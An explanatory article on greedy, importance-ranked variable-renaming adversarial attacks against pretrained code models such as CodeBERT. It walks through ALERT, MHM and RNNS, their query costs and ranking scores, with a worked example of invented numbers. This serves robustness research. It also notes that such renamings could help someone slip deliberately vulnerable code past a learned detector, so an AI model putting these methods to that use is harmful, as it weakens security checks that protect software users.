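# Greedy, importance-ranked variable renaming attacks on pretrained code models

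## What does renaming a variable test in a code model?

A variable-renaming attack takes a program that a machine-learning model classifies correctly and renames some of its variables, searching for names that make the model answer wrongly. Renaming changes the program's text but not what it does. People who rely on a code model want its answers to depend on what a program does, and researchers mostly use these attacks to test whether the answers also depend on the names the programmer chose.

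Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, give an example short enough to print whole. It is a C function that checks whether a buffer is empty:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

A model trained to detect security flaws classified a function correctly. When Yang and colleagues renamed the variable `buffer` to `queue` in the parameter list and the body, the model misclassified the function, even though a compiler would turn both versions into the same instructions.

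*Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a Java example in which the wrong answer is easier to interpret. The program takes a list of numbers, works out how many times 2 divides each one, and keeps the smallest result in a variable called `count`. The model has to predict which programming-contest problem the program solves. It correctly picked "Shift only", but after `count` was renamed to `nil`, it picked "*3 or /2". The two problems are similar, since a solution to "*3 or /2" also counts factors of two, but it adds the results instead of keeping the smallest. The renamed program still has the line that keeps the smallest result, and a reader who followed that line would not confuse the two problems.

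An *identifier* is a name the programmer chooses, such as `buffer` or `count`. The *victim model* is the model under attack. In most of this literature, it started as a pretrained CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT or CodeT5 model.

### How the victim models read a program

All three are transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, and learn in two stages. Pretraining teaches the model general regularities of code from millions of functions without task labels. Fine-tuning then adapts it to one task with labelled examples.

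*A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes how a code model classifies a program. A tokenizer splits the program into tokens. Each token becomes an integer from a fixed vocabulary, and each integer selects a learned vector, the token's *embedding*. The network turns the sequence of embeddings into a probability for each possible label.

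Programmers invent far more names than a model's fixed vocabulary can hold. CodeBERT's vocabulary has 50,265 entries, according to Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) in *CodeXGLUE*, a collection of benchmark datasets for code models. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT therefore use byte-pair encoding, which breaks an unfamiliar word into pieces that the vocabulary does contain. The name `index2dict`, for instance, becomes three *sub-tokens*: `index`, `2` and `dict`. So renaming a variable can change the length of the input as well as its content. An older attack called MHM, which picks names at random from a large fixed collection, changed `buffer` in the function above to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Yang and colleagues point out that such a long name splits into many sub-tokens, which can change the output a good deal. Yang and colleagues also cap the input at 512 tokens, so longer names in a long function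 might push its last lines past the limit.

CodeBERT, the oldest of the three, has 125 million parameters. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBERT*, pretrained it on 2.1 million functions with their documentation and 6.4 million without, in Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go. (C is missing from that list, although one of the standard tests for renaming attacks consists of C functions.) The first of two exercises was *masked-token prediction*. Feng and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in a function and its documentation, and trained the model to predict each hidden token from everything still visible. If $m$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_i$ the original token at position $i$, training minimises

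$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in m} \log p(x_i \mid x^{\text{masked}}),$$

which is small when the model gives the original tokens high probability. Hide `buffer` in the return line of the C function, and the best clue to it is the parameter list, where the name still stands. The exercise thus rewards close attention to names. It also leaves behind a *masked language model*, which can suggest names that fit a given gap, and some attacks use it for exactly that.

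In the second exercise, two small language models filled hidden positions with plausible alternatives, and CodeBERT learned to predict whether each token was the original. This trained it to detect words that don't belong, but it is hard to guess in advance whether that makes it more or less robust to renaming.

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) observe in *GraphCodeBERT* that in an assignment like `v = max_value - min_value`, the name `v` gives almost no information, but knowing where its value comes from helps. They therefore feed their model, GraphCodeBERT, a data-flow graph along with the code. Each node is a variable occurrence, and an edge from one to another means that the second takes its value from the first. Besides masked-token prediction, the model learns to predict hidden edges and to match nodes to tokens in the code. A consistent renaming leaves every edge unchanged, which is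 a reason to expect GraphCodeBERT to hold up better than CodeBERT. However, the names still enter the model as tokens, and nothing forces it to rely on the graph instead.

By contrast, *CodeT5* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) aims to make more use of the names that developers assign. Its pretraining teaches the model to tell which tokens are identifiers and to recover those identifiers when they are masked. CodeT5 also has both an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which can write output, while CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT have only an encoder.

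To make a classifier out of CodeBERT, a developer adds a small network on top. A special marker token stands in front of every input, and the model's final vector for that marker serves as a summary of the whole program. For vulnerability detection, Lu and colleagues pass the program's representation through a two-layer feed-forward network, which produces one score $z_k$ per label, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

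$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model assigns high probability to the correct labels for the training programs. Every token can influence the summary vector, so one new name can shift all the probabilities slightly even when the top label doesn't change, and the attacks depend on these small shifts.

None of these models is recent, and CodeBERT is tiny beside the models that now write code, but they are still the usual test subjects. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (September 2026) targets CodeBERT, CodeT5 and CodeGPT (a GPT-style model of CodeBERT's size), and includes ALERT, Yang and colleagues' attack, among its comparisons. *CodeT5-RNN* (2026) builds a new classifier on CodeT5's encoder. These models presumably remain in use largely because they are convenient. Their weights are public, they run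 on a single graphics card, and they output full probabilities. Success rates against them apply to the 2020 to 2021 generation, and to larger models only where someone has checked.

### Which renamings are legal

If renaming a variable changes the program's behaviour, the attack isn't a valid test of the model. Yang and colleagues guard against this with a set of rules, which the C function above illustrates.

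The attack may rename only local variables, meaning those the snippet defines. These include parameters, as in the example, but not the function name `buffer_empty`, which code elsewhere may call, or `offset`, a field of a structure that the snippet only uses. The attack changes every occurrence of a variable together, because a program with `queue` in the parameter list and `buffer` in the body would not compile. The new name must be valid in the language and not a keyword. (`nil` is allowed in Java, which uses `null` for the absent value.) It must also appear nowhere else in the code, since otherwise two variables could merge into one. The attack leaves alone any variable that shares its name with a field, because a search-and-replace tool could easily change the wrong one.

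These rules are stricter than the language requires. For example, they forbid `offset->offset`, which a C compiler would accept. This strictness lets the tester know without running the program that its behavior is unchanged, which matters when the tests use single functions that cannot run alone.

### What the attacker sees, and how to score an attack

The attacks in this family assume *score-based black-box access*, which means the attacker can send a program to the victim model and read the probability of every label, but cannot see weights or gradients. Each program sent is one *query*. The model's *confidence*, written $M(x)[y]$, is the probability that the model $M$ gives to the correct label $y$ of a program $x$. The attacker tries to lower this confidence until any one of the wrong labels becomes more probable.

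Yang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that models usually run on remote servers, which outsiders access through an interface that returns outputs. The assumption is still generous, because many services return an answer without probabilities. Wen and colleagues cite ChatGPT as a system whose probabilities are unavailable.

The main measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR). Let $X$ be the set of programs that contain at least one local variable and that the victim model classifies correctly, and let $x'$ be the renamed program that the attack produces from $x$. Then

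$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in X : M(x') \neq M(x)\}|}{|X|}.$$

ASR excludes programs that the model already gets wrong, so its denominator can be small. The test set for one common task has 132 programs, and Wen and colleagues' CodeBERT classifies 109 of them (82.58%) correctly. Each of those 109 programs accounts for about 0.9 percentage points of ASR, so a gap of two or three points between attacks is a difference of about two or three programs.

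The second measure is the *query count*. Zhang and colleagues take the average over all attacked programs,

$$\text{QC} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} q(x),$$

where $q(x)$ is the number of queries the attack spends on $x$, whether or not it succeeds. Wen and colleagues define it as the number of queries used to generate successful adversarial code. The difference is not small. Suppose an attack succeeds on three programs after 100, 200 and 300 queries and gives up on a fourth after 1,000. The first definition gives 400 queries per program, and an average over the successes alone gives 200. Query counts from different papers are comparable only after a look at who counted what.

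Queries matter because the attacker needs one to test each renamed version of a program. A program with five variables and 30 possible new names for each has $31^5$ versions, counting the option to keep a variable's original name. That is more than 28 million, so no attacker tries them all.

### The tasks

Four classification tasks come up again and again. The test-set sizes and accuracies below are those of Wen and colleagues.

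| Task | What the model predicts | Dataset | Test set | CodeBERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | whether a C function contains a security flaw | Devign | 2,732 functions | 63.98% |
| Clone detection | whether two Java methods do the same thing | BigCloneBench | 4,000 pairs | 93.68% |
| Authorship attribution | which of 66 programmers wrote a Python file | Google Code Jam | 132 files | 82.58% |
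| Problem classification | which of 250 contest problems a Java program solves | Java250 | 12,500 programs | 95.25% |

For *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) collected code changes whose descriptions contained security-related words, had a team label each one by hand as fixing a vulnerability or not, and took the affected functions as they stood before the change. The work took about 600 hours. The version in general use has 27,318 functions from two open-source projects, the emulator QEMU and the video library FFmpeg. Models do poorly on this dataset, which makes a successful attack on them harder to interpret.

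BigCloneBench contains over six million pairs of Java methods that do the same thing and 260,000 that do not, but they cover only ten functionalities. Yang and colleagues balanced the two kinds and sampled 90,102 pairs for training. The Google Code Jam data started with ten files from each of 70 contestants, and 660 files remained after Yang and colleagues removed the C++ files. Java250 is a subset of *CodeNet* (2021), IBM's collection of 14 million code samples in 55 languages.

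Each research team fine-tunes its own victim models, so two papers that both report an ASR "on CodeBERT" have attacked different models. Yang and colleagues' CodeBERT, for example, reaches 90.35% on authorship, almost eight points above the figure in the table.

### When a name is a shortcut

If a legal renaming changes a model's correct answer, that answer depended at least partly on the old name. The model may have learned a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the right label in the training data but doesn't affect what the program does. For example, a variable called `count` may be more common in contest solutions to certain problems. A model that relies on this pattern will score well on test programs from the same source but fail on code by programmers who name variables differently.

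Lu and colleagues found a strong sign of such dependence without any attack. They tested CodeBERT on code search, where the model ranks Python functions by how well they match an English description. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the right function, so 1 is perfect. CodeBERT scored 0.869 with the original names, but only 0.507 after they replaced function and variable names with neutral ones such as `func` and `arg0`. Part of that fall is unsurprising, because a function's name often describes the function and so matches an English query. The result does not separate this effect from the contribution of local variables, but a renaming attack that leaves function names unchanged does.

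Models can also score well on tests by relying on other shortcuts. *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT* (2022) reports a significant drop in CodeBERT's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, on BigCloneBench code with functionalities outside its usual test data. The drop is consistent with a model that has learned what a few familiar functionalities look like, but it does not show that names in particular are the cause. Controlled renaming can help answer that question.

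The method is a form of metamorphic testing, which *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) reviews. The tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the output, then checks that the output stays the same. Renaming suits this well because it preserves the program's behaviour by construction. Wen and colleagues add a practical reason to test renaming, since naming conventions vary between teams, organisations and cultures, and a model that works well under only some of them serves only some programmers. Yang and colleagues also mention in passing that someone who writes vulnerable code on purpose may want a detector to miss it.

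This reasoning fits authorship attribution badly. A programmer's choice of names is part of their style, so a model that identifies an author partly by names is using real evidence. If the names change and the model picks someone else, it has made much the same mistake as a handwriting expert deceived by a good forgery. On the other three tasks, the correct answer depends on what the code does, so a changed answer is much harder to excuse.

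## How does the greedy attack work, and how many queries does it need?

A greedy attack renames one variable at a time. It tries each *candidate name* (a possible replacement) for a variable, keeps the name that hurts the model's performance most, and goes on to the next variable without reconsidering earlier choices. For a program with five variables and 30 candidate names for each, it tests at most 150 of the more than 28 million possible versions. The greedy method can miss a renaming that would succeed, but it needs few queries, and many attacks on code models use it. Wen and colleagues count ALERT, CodeAttack and RNNS (the nearest-neighbour attack of 2023) among them. Strike, which *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* introduced in September 2026, first changes a program's structure and then renames variables greedily.

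### From words to variables

The method comes from attacks on text classifiers. For example, an attacker might replace a few words in a positive film review with synonyms so that a sentiment model classifies it as negative. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with the number of words, just as the number of possible renamings grows with the number of variables. A text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*).

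*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, an early greedy attack that replaces words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. For every word in the text, PWWS tries all the synonyms and records the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It also replaces each word with an "unknown" marker to measure how much the classifier relies on it. PWWS combines the two measurements to rank the words, then substitutes them in that order until the label changes. On film reviews, this cut the accuracy of a convolutional network from 86.55% to 5.50%. But PWWS tries every synonym of every word before it makes its first substitution, so an easy text needs almost as many queries as a hard one.

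*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack called TextFooler. It starts with the step that needs fewer queries per word, deleting each word in turn and ranking the words by how much the prediction changes. It then works down the ranking, looking for synonyms only for the words it reaches. For each one, it considers up to 50 synonyms and filters out those that change the part of speech or alter the meaning of the sentence too much. If any remaining synonym changes the label, TextFooler picks the one that stays closest to the original meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that makes the correct label least probable and moves to the next word. Against BERT, a pretrained language model, it used an average of 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 on news articles of about 885 words. Across all five text classification datasets, it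 used roughly five to eight queries per word.

Yang and colleagues took their idea of ranking from *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which masks each word instead of deleting it and takes the candidates from a masked language model. On a set of longer film reviews, BERT-Attack needed 454 queries, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler, and left the victim model with slightly lower accuracy (11.4% against 13.6%). The reduction in queries doesn't come from the search alone, because BERT-Attack also used different candidates and considered only a fixed share of the top-ranked words.

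None of these attacks carries over to code unchanged. In *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) tried a genetic attack designed for English on C and C++ programs. It misled a recurrent neural network on 92.5% of 1,000 programs, but only 11.1% of the misleading programs were valid code, and most of the others did not compile. The attack did not account for syntax, so inconsistent renaming was presumably only one of several ways it broke programs. Their own attack, MHM, renames every occurrence of a variable together. It misled the same network on 71.3% of programs, and all the misleading programs were valid.

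In a sentence, a word that appears twice can give way to a synonym in one place and stay in the other. The occurrences of a variable have to change together, so the greedy search for code works through variables instead of word positions. This makes the search shorter, since a function that fills a page may have only a handful of local variables. It also makes each step bigger, since one new name can alter a dozen tokens at once. And some of the machinery becomes unnecessary. TextFooler checks every synonym because a bad one could change what the sentence means, while a legal renaming never changes what the program does. (Whether the new name looks sensible to a programmer is a separate matter.)

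### ALERT's greedy stage, line by line

ALERT has a greedy stage and, for programs on which that fails, a genetic algorithm that searches more widely. The greedy stage, as Yang and colleagues set it out, comes to this:

```text
query the original program
list its local variables
for each occurrence of each variable:
    hide that occurrence and query
sort the variables by importance score, highest first

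for each variable, in that order:
    for each of its candidate names:
        rename every occurrence and query
        if the label is wrong: stop, the attack has succeeded
    keep the candidate that gave the lowest confidence
```

The first query gives the model's baseline confidence in the correct label. ALERT then replaces each occurrence of a variable, one at a time, with a marker for an unknown token and queries the model to measure how far its confidence drops. The variable's *importance score* is the sum of these drops. The programs in this step break the rule that all occurrences change together, and most of them wouldn't compile, but this does no harm because the attack uses them only to rank the variables.

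The main loop starts with the most important variable. Its candidate names come from a masked language model that the attacker runs separately, so generating them takes computing time but no queries to the victim. ALERT replaces every occurrence of the variable with the first candidate and queries the victim. If the label is now wrong, the attack ends. If not, ALERT restores the old name and tries the next candidate. If every candidate fails, ALERT renames the variable to the one that produced the lowest confidence.

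After renaming the first variable, the attack tests candidate names for the second on the renamed program. A name that would have little effect on the model's prediction for the original program may now be enough to change it, because the first renaming has already lowered the model's confidence. Variables that the attack never reaches keep their names, so Yang and colleagues expect a good ranking to produce more natural programs as well as save queries.

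The published description is ambiguous about when the attack stops. In the pseudocode, it stops at the first candidate that changes the label, but in the prose, it creates all the variants for a variable, sends them to the model, and then checks whether any succeeded. Sending the variants together suits a graphics card, which processes programs in batches, but it can use more queries.

The pseudocode also picks the candidate name that gives the lowest confidence, without comparing it with the current name. Taken literally, it would rename a variable even if every candidate made the model more confident. TextFooler and BERT-Attack both have an explicit check that prevents this. Yang and colleagues describe choosing the variant that most reduces the confidence, which suggests that they intend the same. A sensible implementation keeps the current name unless a candidate lowers the confidence.

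### A worked example

The following C function and all the numbers attached to it are invented. The function counts the non-zero bytes in a buffer:

```c
static int count_set(const uint8_t *buf, int len)
{
    int total = 0;
    if (!buf)
        return total;
    while (len > 0) {
        len--;
        total += buf[len] != 0;
    }
    return total;
}
```

The function has three local variables. `buf` occurs three times, and `len` and `total` occur four times each, making 11 occurrences altogether. Suppose a vulnerability detector correctly labels the function as safe with a confidence of 0.91, and the attack has 30 candidate names for each variable. Because there are only two labels, the predicted label changes once this confidence drops below 0.5.

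| Step | What happens | Queries | Running total | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The attack sends the original function | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Ranking | It hides the 11 occurrences one at a time; `buf` comes first, then `len`, then `total` | 11 | 12 | 0.91 |
| `buf` | All 30 candidates fail; `data` does best, so it stays | 30 | 42 | 0.68 |
| `len` | The 18th candidate, `size`, changes the label | 18 | 60 | 0.46 |

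The attack succeeds after 60 queries, without trying any candidates for `total`. If it had sent all 30 candidates for `len` as one batch, it would have used 72 queries. If no candidate for `len` or `total` had produced a wrong label, it would have tried every candidate for every variable and failed after $1 + 11 + 90 = 102$ queries.

Even those 102 queries are far fewer than the $31^3 = 29{,}791$ ways to name the three variables. The attack needs so few because it never revisits a replacement. Once `data` has replaced `buf`, the attack doesn't test whether another name for `buf` that did worse alone would have worked better combined with a new name for `len`.

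### How the query count grows

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let a program have $V$ variables with $N$ occurrences in total, and let the attack have $K$ candidates for each variable. Then the number of queries $Q$ satisfies

$$Q \le 1 + N + KV.$$

The 1 is the baseline, $N$ is the cost of ranking, and $KV$ is the cost of trying every candidate once. If variables have different numbers of candidates, the sum of those numbers takes the place of $KV$. An attack that succeeds on the $r$-th candidate of the $j$-th variable in the ranking uses exactly

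$$Q = 1 + N + K(j-1) + r,$$

provided that it stops at once. In the example, $j = 2$ and $r = 18$.

$K$ may be larger than 30. Yang and colleagues generate 60 candidates for each occurrence of a variable and keep the 30 most similar to the old name. They then merge the lists for all the variable's occurrences and remove duplicates and invalid names. By that description, a variable that occurs four times could have as many as 120 candidates if its lists had nothing in common. The lists probably overlap a good deal, so the real number should be lower.

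Ranking usually takes fewer queries than the search. If a variable occurs $m$ times on average, ranking takes $m$ queries per variable and a full search takes $K$. In the example, $m$ is a little under 4 and $K$ is 30, so ranking accounts for about a tenth of the maximum query count. Ranking would take more queries than a full search only if the average variable occurred more than 30 times.

The formula also shows where a good ranking can save queries. A failed attack always uses the full $1 + N + KV$, in whatever order it takes the variables, because it has to try everything before it gives up. Only successful attacks can finish early. This matters a great deal when most attacks fail. Against CodeBERT, ALERT's greedy stage has an average success rate of 34.30%. Suppose that every program were like the example, with 60 queries for a success and 102 for a failure. The mean would be

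$$0.343 \times 60 + 0.657 \times 102 \approx 88$$

queries per program. With perfect luck, so that every success came on the first candidate of the first variable after just 13 queries, the mean would still be about 71. A paper that averages over successes alone would report 60 in one case and 13 in the other, which makes the search look far more sensitive to the order of the variables than an attacker's total bill would be.

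An attacker could skip the ranking and let the candidates themselves decide which variable to rename. Strike does this. In each round it tries all the candidates for all the variables it has not yet renamed, then makes the single most damaging change. With $V$ variables, the rounds add up to

$$KV + K(V-1) + \dots + K = \frac{KV(V+1)}{2}$$

queries if nothing cuts the search short. For three variables with 30 candidates each, that is 180, against 90 plus the ranking queries for ALERT's method. For ten variables, it is 1,650 against 300 plus ranking. Strike keeps its cost down by stopping after two renamings in a row fail to lower the confidence.

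Ranking doesn't always save queries. Yang and colleagues' `buffer_empty` has just one local variable, which occurs twice, so an attack that follows the procedure exactly wastes two queries on ranking a single variable. With two variables and 30 candidates each, ranking reduces the maximum number of queries only if the variables occur fewer than 30 times in total.

The difference between linear and quadratic growth in queries is clear in text, where inputs are long. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses with both methods, using the same synonyms. The unranked greedy search succeeded on 93.2% of reviews and needed 3,668 queries on average, while a search that ranked words by hiding them succeeded on 92.3% and needed 344. On much shorter film reviews, the ranked search used 58 queries against 214, but it succeeded on only 53.6% of reviews against 78.6%.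 Most functions have few variables, so they are closer to the short reviews in this respect, and the unranked search may be worth the extra queries. This is a guess based on text, though, and variables differ from words in too many ways to expect the same percentages for code.

### Greedy search against random sampling

Yang and colleagues tested whether ALERT's guided search helps by comparing it with MHM. Some of the original MHM's new names are very strange and may affect the model's predictions for that reason alone, so Yang and colleagues built MHM-NS, a version that draws on the same candidate names as ALERT. Any difference in success between ALERT and MHM-NS then has to come from the search.

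MHM is based on Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a statistical method for exploring a large set of possibilities by a partly random walk. In each iteration it picks a variable at random, picks a new name at random, and then decides whether to accept the change. If $x$ is the current program and $x'$ the proposed one, it accepts with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{1 - M(x')[y]}{1 - M(x)[y]}\right),$$

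where $M(x)[y]$ is the model's confidence in the correct label, as before. A change that lowers the confidence always goes through. One that raises it may go through as well. For instance, if the confidence is 0.80 and the proposed name would raise it to 0.84, the ratio is $0.16 / 0.20$, and MHM accepts the step backwards four times out of five. This lets the walk escape from dead ends, and it can rename the same variable again and again, neither of which ALERT's greedy stage can do. But it also spends many queries on changes that do not help.

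The greedy stage came out ahead on all three tasks and both models:

| Task | CodeBERT: MHM-NS | CodeBERT: greedy | GraphCodeBERT: MHM-NS | GraphCodeBERT: greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 35.66% | 49.42% | 55.17% | 71.98% |
| Clone detection | 20.05% | 23.20% | 3.42% | 6.75% |
| Authorship attribution | 19.27% | 30.28% | 32.11% | 46.79% |
| Average | 24.99% | 34.30% | 30.23% | 42.17% |

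The averages give each task equal weight, although authorship attribution has far fewer programs than the other two. The authorship attribution percentages against CodeBERT match 33 successes out of 109 for the greedy stage and 21 out of 109 for MHM-NS, so the 11-point gap is 12 programs. The gain on vulnerability detection is more reliable because the test set is much larger. On clone detection, the greedy stage gained only about three points on either model, though this nearly doubled a very low success rate for GraphCodeBERT.

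The greedy stage also used 82.57% fewer queries, so MHM-NS needed almost six times as many. With the genetic algorithm added, ALERT still used 49.62% fewer. Yang and colleagues plot the counts for each task only as normalised values, so the plots don't show how many queries a typical program took.

Part of this saving depends on when each attack stops. The greedy stage stops when it runs out of candidates. MHM-NS has no natural end, so Yang and colleagues limited it to 100 iterations. In a trial on 5% of the vulnerability test data, more than 95% of MHM's successes had come by then. They also followed the MHM paper in sampling 30 names per iteration. In the algorithm Zhang, Li and colleagues published, MHM chooses one of the sampled names at random and needs only one new query to judge it, but Yang and colleagues write that MHM queries the victim many times in each iteration. If every sampled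 name requires a query, a failed run uses up to 3,000 queries, compared with 102 for the greedy search in the worked example. Both attacks fail on most programs against CodeBERT, so the number of queries in a failed run strongly affects the totals. A tighter limit would have narrowed the gap in queries, but MHM-NS would have lost some of its successes.

Still, the greedy stage had a higher success rate than the other attack and used far fewer queries. A different limit is unlikely to reverse that result.

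It is much less clear how much the ranking contributes. Yang and colleagues write that a search guided by importance finds successful renamings faster than random sampling does, but the two attacks they compare, ALERT and MHM-NS, differ in several ways. ALERT takes variables in order of importance, while MHM-NS takes them at random. ALERT also tries every candidate name for a variable, picks the best, and renames each variable only once. Most of the gain might come from testing every candidate, and little from the order of the variables.

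Yoo and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on text, where a new attack often introduces a new search method and a new set of permitted substitutions together, so nobody can tell which raised the success rate. MHM-NS avoids this problem by using the same substitute names as ALERT. But a search method also has separate parts. Wen and colleagues treat finding the vulnerable variables and searching for their new names as two components, and observe that earlier work on code had done little to explore how the choice of each affects the result.

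A cleaner test would keep ALERT's candidates, main loop and stopping rule, and shuffle only the order of the variables. The shuffled version would use $N$ fewer queries on every program before the main loop, because it skips the ranking. If both versions succeeded equally often, ranking would lower the average query count only if it shortened the main loop in successful attacks by more than $N$ divided by the success rate, on average. With the figures used above, 11 occurrences and a success rate of 34.30%, that is about 32 queries per success, slightly more than it takes to try all the candidates for one variable.

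## How are variables ranked, and how much does the ranking matter?

An importance score should predict how far the victim model's confidence will fall once the attack finds the best new name for a variable. Finding this out for certain requires trying every candidate name, which is the search that ranking is meant to shorten. Attackers therefore use a quicker measurement, such as hiding the name or trying a few standard ones, even though it sometimes ranks the wrong variable first.

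### Hiding the name

ALERT hides one occurrence of a variable at a time. Let $x_{-i}$ be the program $x$ with an unknown-token marker in place of the name at position $i$. Yang and colleagues define the importance of that occurrence as

$$IS_i = M(x)[y] - M(x_{-i})[y],$$

the drop in the model's confidence in the correct label $y$. The score of a variable $v$ is the sum over all the positions where it occurs:

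$$OIS_v = \sum_{i \in \text{pos}(v)} IS_i.$$

A positive value means the model was more confident in the correct answer with the name visible. The ranking takes $N$ queries, one for each occurrence in the program.

Yang and colleagues sum the drops because the attack renames every occurrence of a variable at once. A variable that hardly matters in any one place may still be a good target if it appears often. They compare the score to a gradient, which shows where a small change in the input moves the output most.

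The sum equals the effect of renaming the whole variable only if each occurrence contributes separately. Often it won't, because the same name in five places mostly gives the model the same information five times. Take an invented function with a variable `state` that occurs five times and a parameter `flags` that the function never uses, so that it occurs once:

| Variable | Occurrences | Drop from hiding one | Importance score | Drop from renaming all |
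|---|---|---|---|---|
| `state` | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| `flags` | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Hiding one `state` barely lowers the model's confidence because the other four remain visible. ALERT therefore ranks `flags` first and tries all its candidates before it reaches `state`, the variable that matters. The sum can also overstate a variable's importance. If the prediction depends on a name being visible in both of two places, hiding either occurrence or both might lower confidence by the same 0.20, but the score would be 0.40.

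An attacker could avoid both errors by hiding all occurrences of a variable at once. This would also take only one query per variable instead of one per occurrence.

It would not solve the problem that the marker itself doesn't look like a real name. CodeBERT's tokenizer splits unfamiliar names into pieces it knows, so the model has presumably seen the unknown marker rarely or never in training, and some of the drop may come from the strangeness of the input. The marker also only removes information, so hiding an uninformative name such as `x1` may change nothing, even if replacing it with a misleading name could do a lot of damage.

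### Trying a few preset names

RNNS ranks variables with real names instead. Zhang and colleagues replace every occurrence of a variable with each of 16 preset names, between one and five characters long, and record the probability of every label each time. The score, which they call uncertainty, is the variance of those probabilities, averaged over the labels:

$$U_v = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \operatorname{Var}_{n \in A}\big(M(x_{v \to n})[k]\big).$$

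Here $A$ is the set of preset names, $C$ is the number of labels, and $x_{v \to n}$ is the program with $v$ renamed to $n$. The ranking takes $16V$ queries for $V$ variables, which is more than ALERT's $N$ unless the average variable occurs more than 16 times.

Because all the occurrences change together, this score would probably have caught `state`. But the variance measures only how much the 16 results differ from one another, and the original program isn't among them. Suppose a model with two labels starts at a confidence of 0.90, and all 16 names for one variable lower it to 0.60. The variance is zero, so the variable goes to the bottom of the list, even though each of those names takes the model three quarters of the way to a wrong answer. A second variable, for which eight names give 0.85 and eight give 0.95, has a variance of 0.0025 and ranks above it. The eight names that raise the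 model's confidence add as much to that variance as the eight that lower it.

Real results will rarely be this clear-cut, but Zhang and colleagues warn of a similar problem. They advise against names whose length differs too much from the original, because such names reduce the model's confidence so far that the probabilities all converge on one point and the score stops distinguishing between variables.

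RNNS has much higher success rates than ALERT in the RNNS paper's experiments, but it also chooses new names differently. The paper includes an ablation, which removes part of a method to see what it contributes. This ablation removes the limits on new names but keeps the ranking the same, so it doesn't show whether the variance score helps.

### Using the candidates themselves

PWWS, the attack on text that Ren and colleagues introduced, combines hiding a word with trying all its synonyms. Carried over to variables, let $S_v$ be the drop from hiding $v$, and let $\Delta P_v$ be the largest drop that any candidate name for $v$ produces. The score is

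$$H_v = \frac{e^{S_v}}{\sum_u e^{S_u}} \cdot \Delta P_v.$$

The sum in the denominator is the same for every variable, so the order depends only on $e^{S_v}\,\Delta P_v$. The exponential makes little difference when the drops from hiding are small. In the example above, `state` gets $e^{0.05} \times 0.40 \approx 0.42$ and `flags` gets $e^{0.10} \times 0.10 \approx 0.11$. The order is now right because the attack has already tried every candidate for both variables.

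Ren and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect of the best synonym is a more useful part of the formula than the drop from hiding the word. They compared PWWS with two simpler attacks on text that chose synonyms in the same way. One replaced words from left to right, and the other ranked them by the drop from hiding each word. Across six pairs of dataset and classifier, ranking by hiding lowered accuracy more than reading order in three, less in two, and by the same amount in one. On film reviews, it left a convolutional network with 9.64% accuracy, against 10.00% for reading order. PWWS lowered accuracy the most in all six pairs. On a set of questions from Yahoo! Answers, it reduced one classifier's accuracy to 53.00%, while both simpler attacks reduced it to 62.50%.

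### Recomputing the order

All these scores describe the original program and may be out of date after the first renaming. Suppose the model treats the names `src` and `dst` as evidence that a function copies memory. While both are visible, hiding either one has little effect on the model's output. Once the attack has renamed `src`, the model may depend much more on `dst`.

Wen and colleagues therefore propose *dynamic* ranking, which recomputes the scores of the remaining variables after each renaming. The first pass covers $V$ variables, the next $V-1$, and so on. If every variable occurs equally often, summed masking takes up to $N(V+1)/2$ queries instead of $N$.

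The costs differ widely. The last column below assumes eight variables with four occurrences and 30 candidates each.

| Score | Ranking queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summed mask drop | $N$ | 32 |
| Variance over 16 names | $16V$ | 128 |
| PWWS-style weighting | $N + KV$ | 272 |
| Summed mask drop, recomputed | up to $N(V+1)/2$ | 144 |
| Variance over 16 names, recomputed | up to $8V(V+1)$ | 576 |

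The search takes at most 240 queries in this example, so an attack that recomputes the variance score could use more than twice as many queries to choose variables as to try names for them. The PWWS figure of 272 queries overstates the extra work of ranking, because 240 of them test candidate names that the attack can then use.

### When ranking pays for itself

Suppose that exactly one of the eight variables is vulnerable, meaning that some candidate name for it changes the label, and that renaming the others achieves nothing. In a random order, the vulnerable variable is equally likely to be in any position, so the attack tries an average of 3.5 other variables first. At 30 candidates each, that wastes 105 queries. A perfect ranking avoids these queries by putting the vulnerable variable first, but computing the ranking takes 32 queries, so a successful attack uses 73 fewer queries on average.

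If no variable is vulnerable, the attack has to try everything in any order, and the 32 ranking queries are a pure loss. With a success rate of $p$, ranking breaks even when

$$73p = 32(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{32}{105} \approx 30\%.$$

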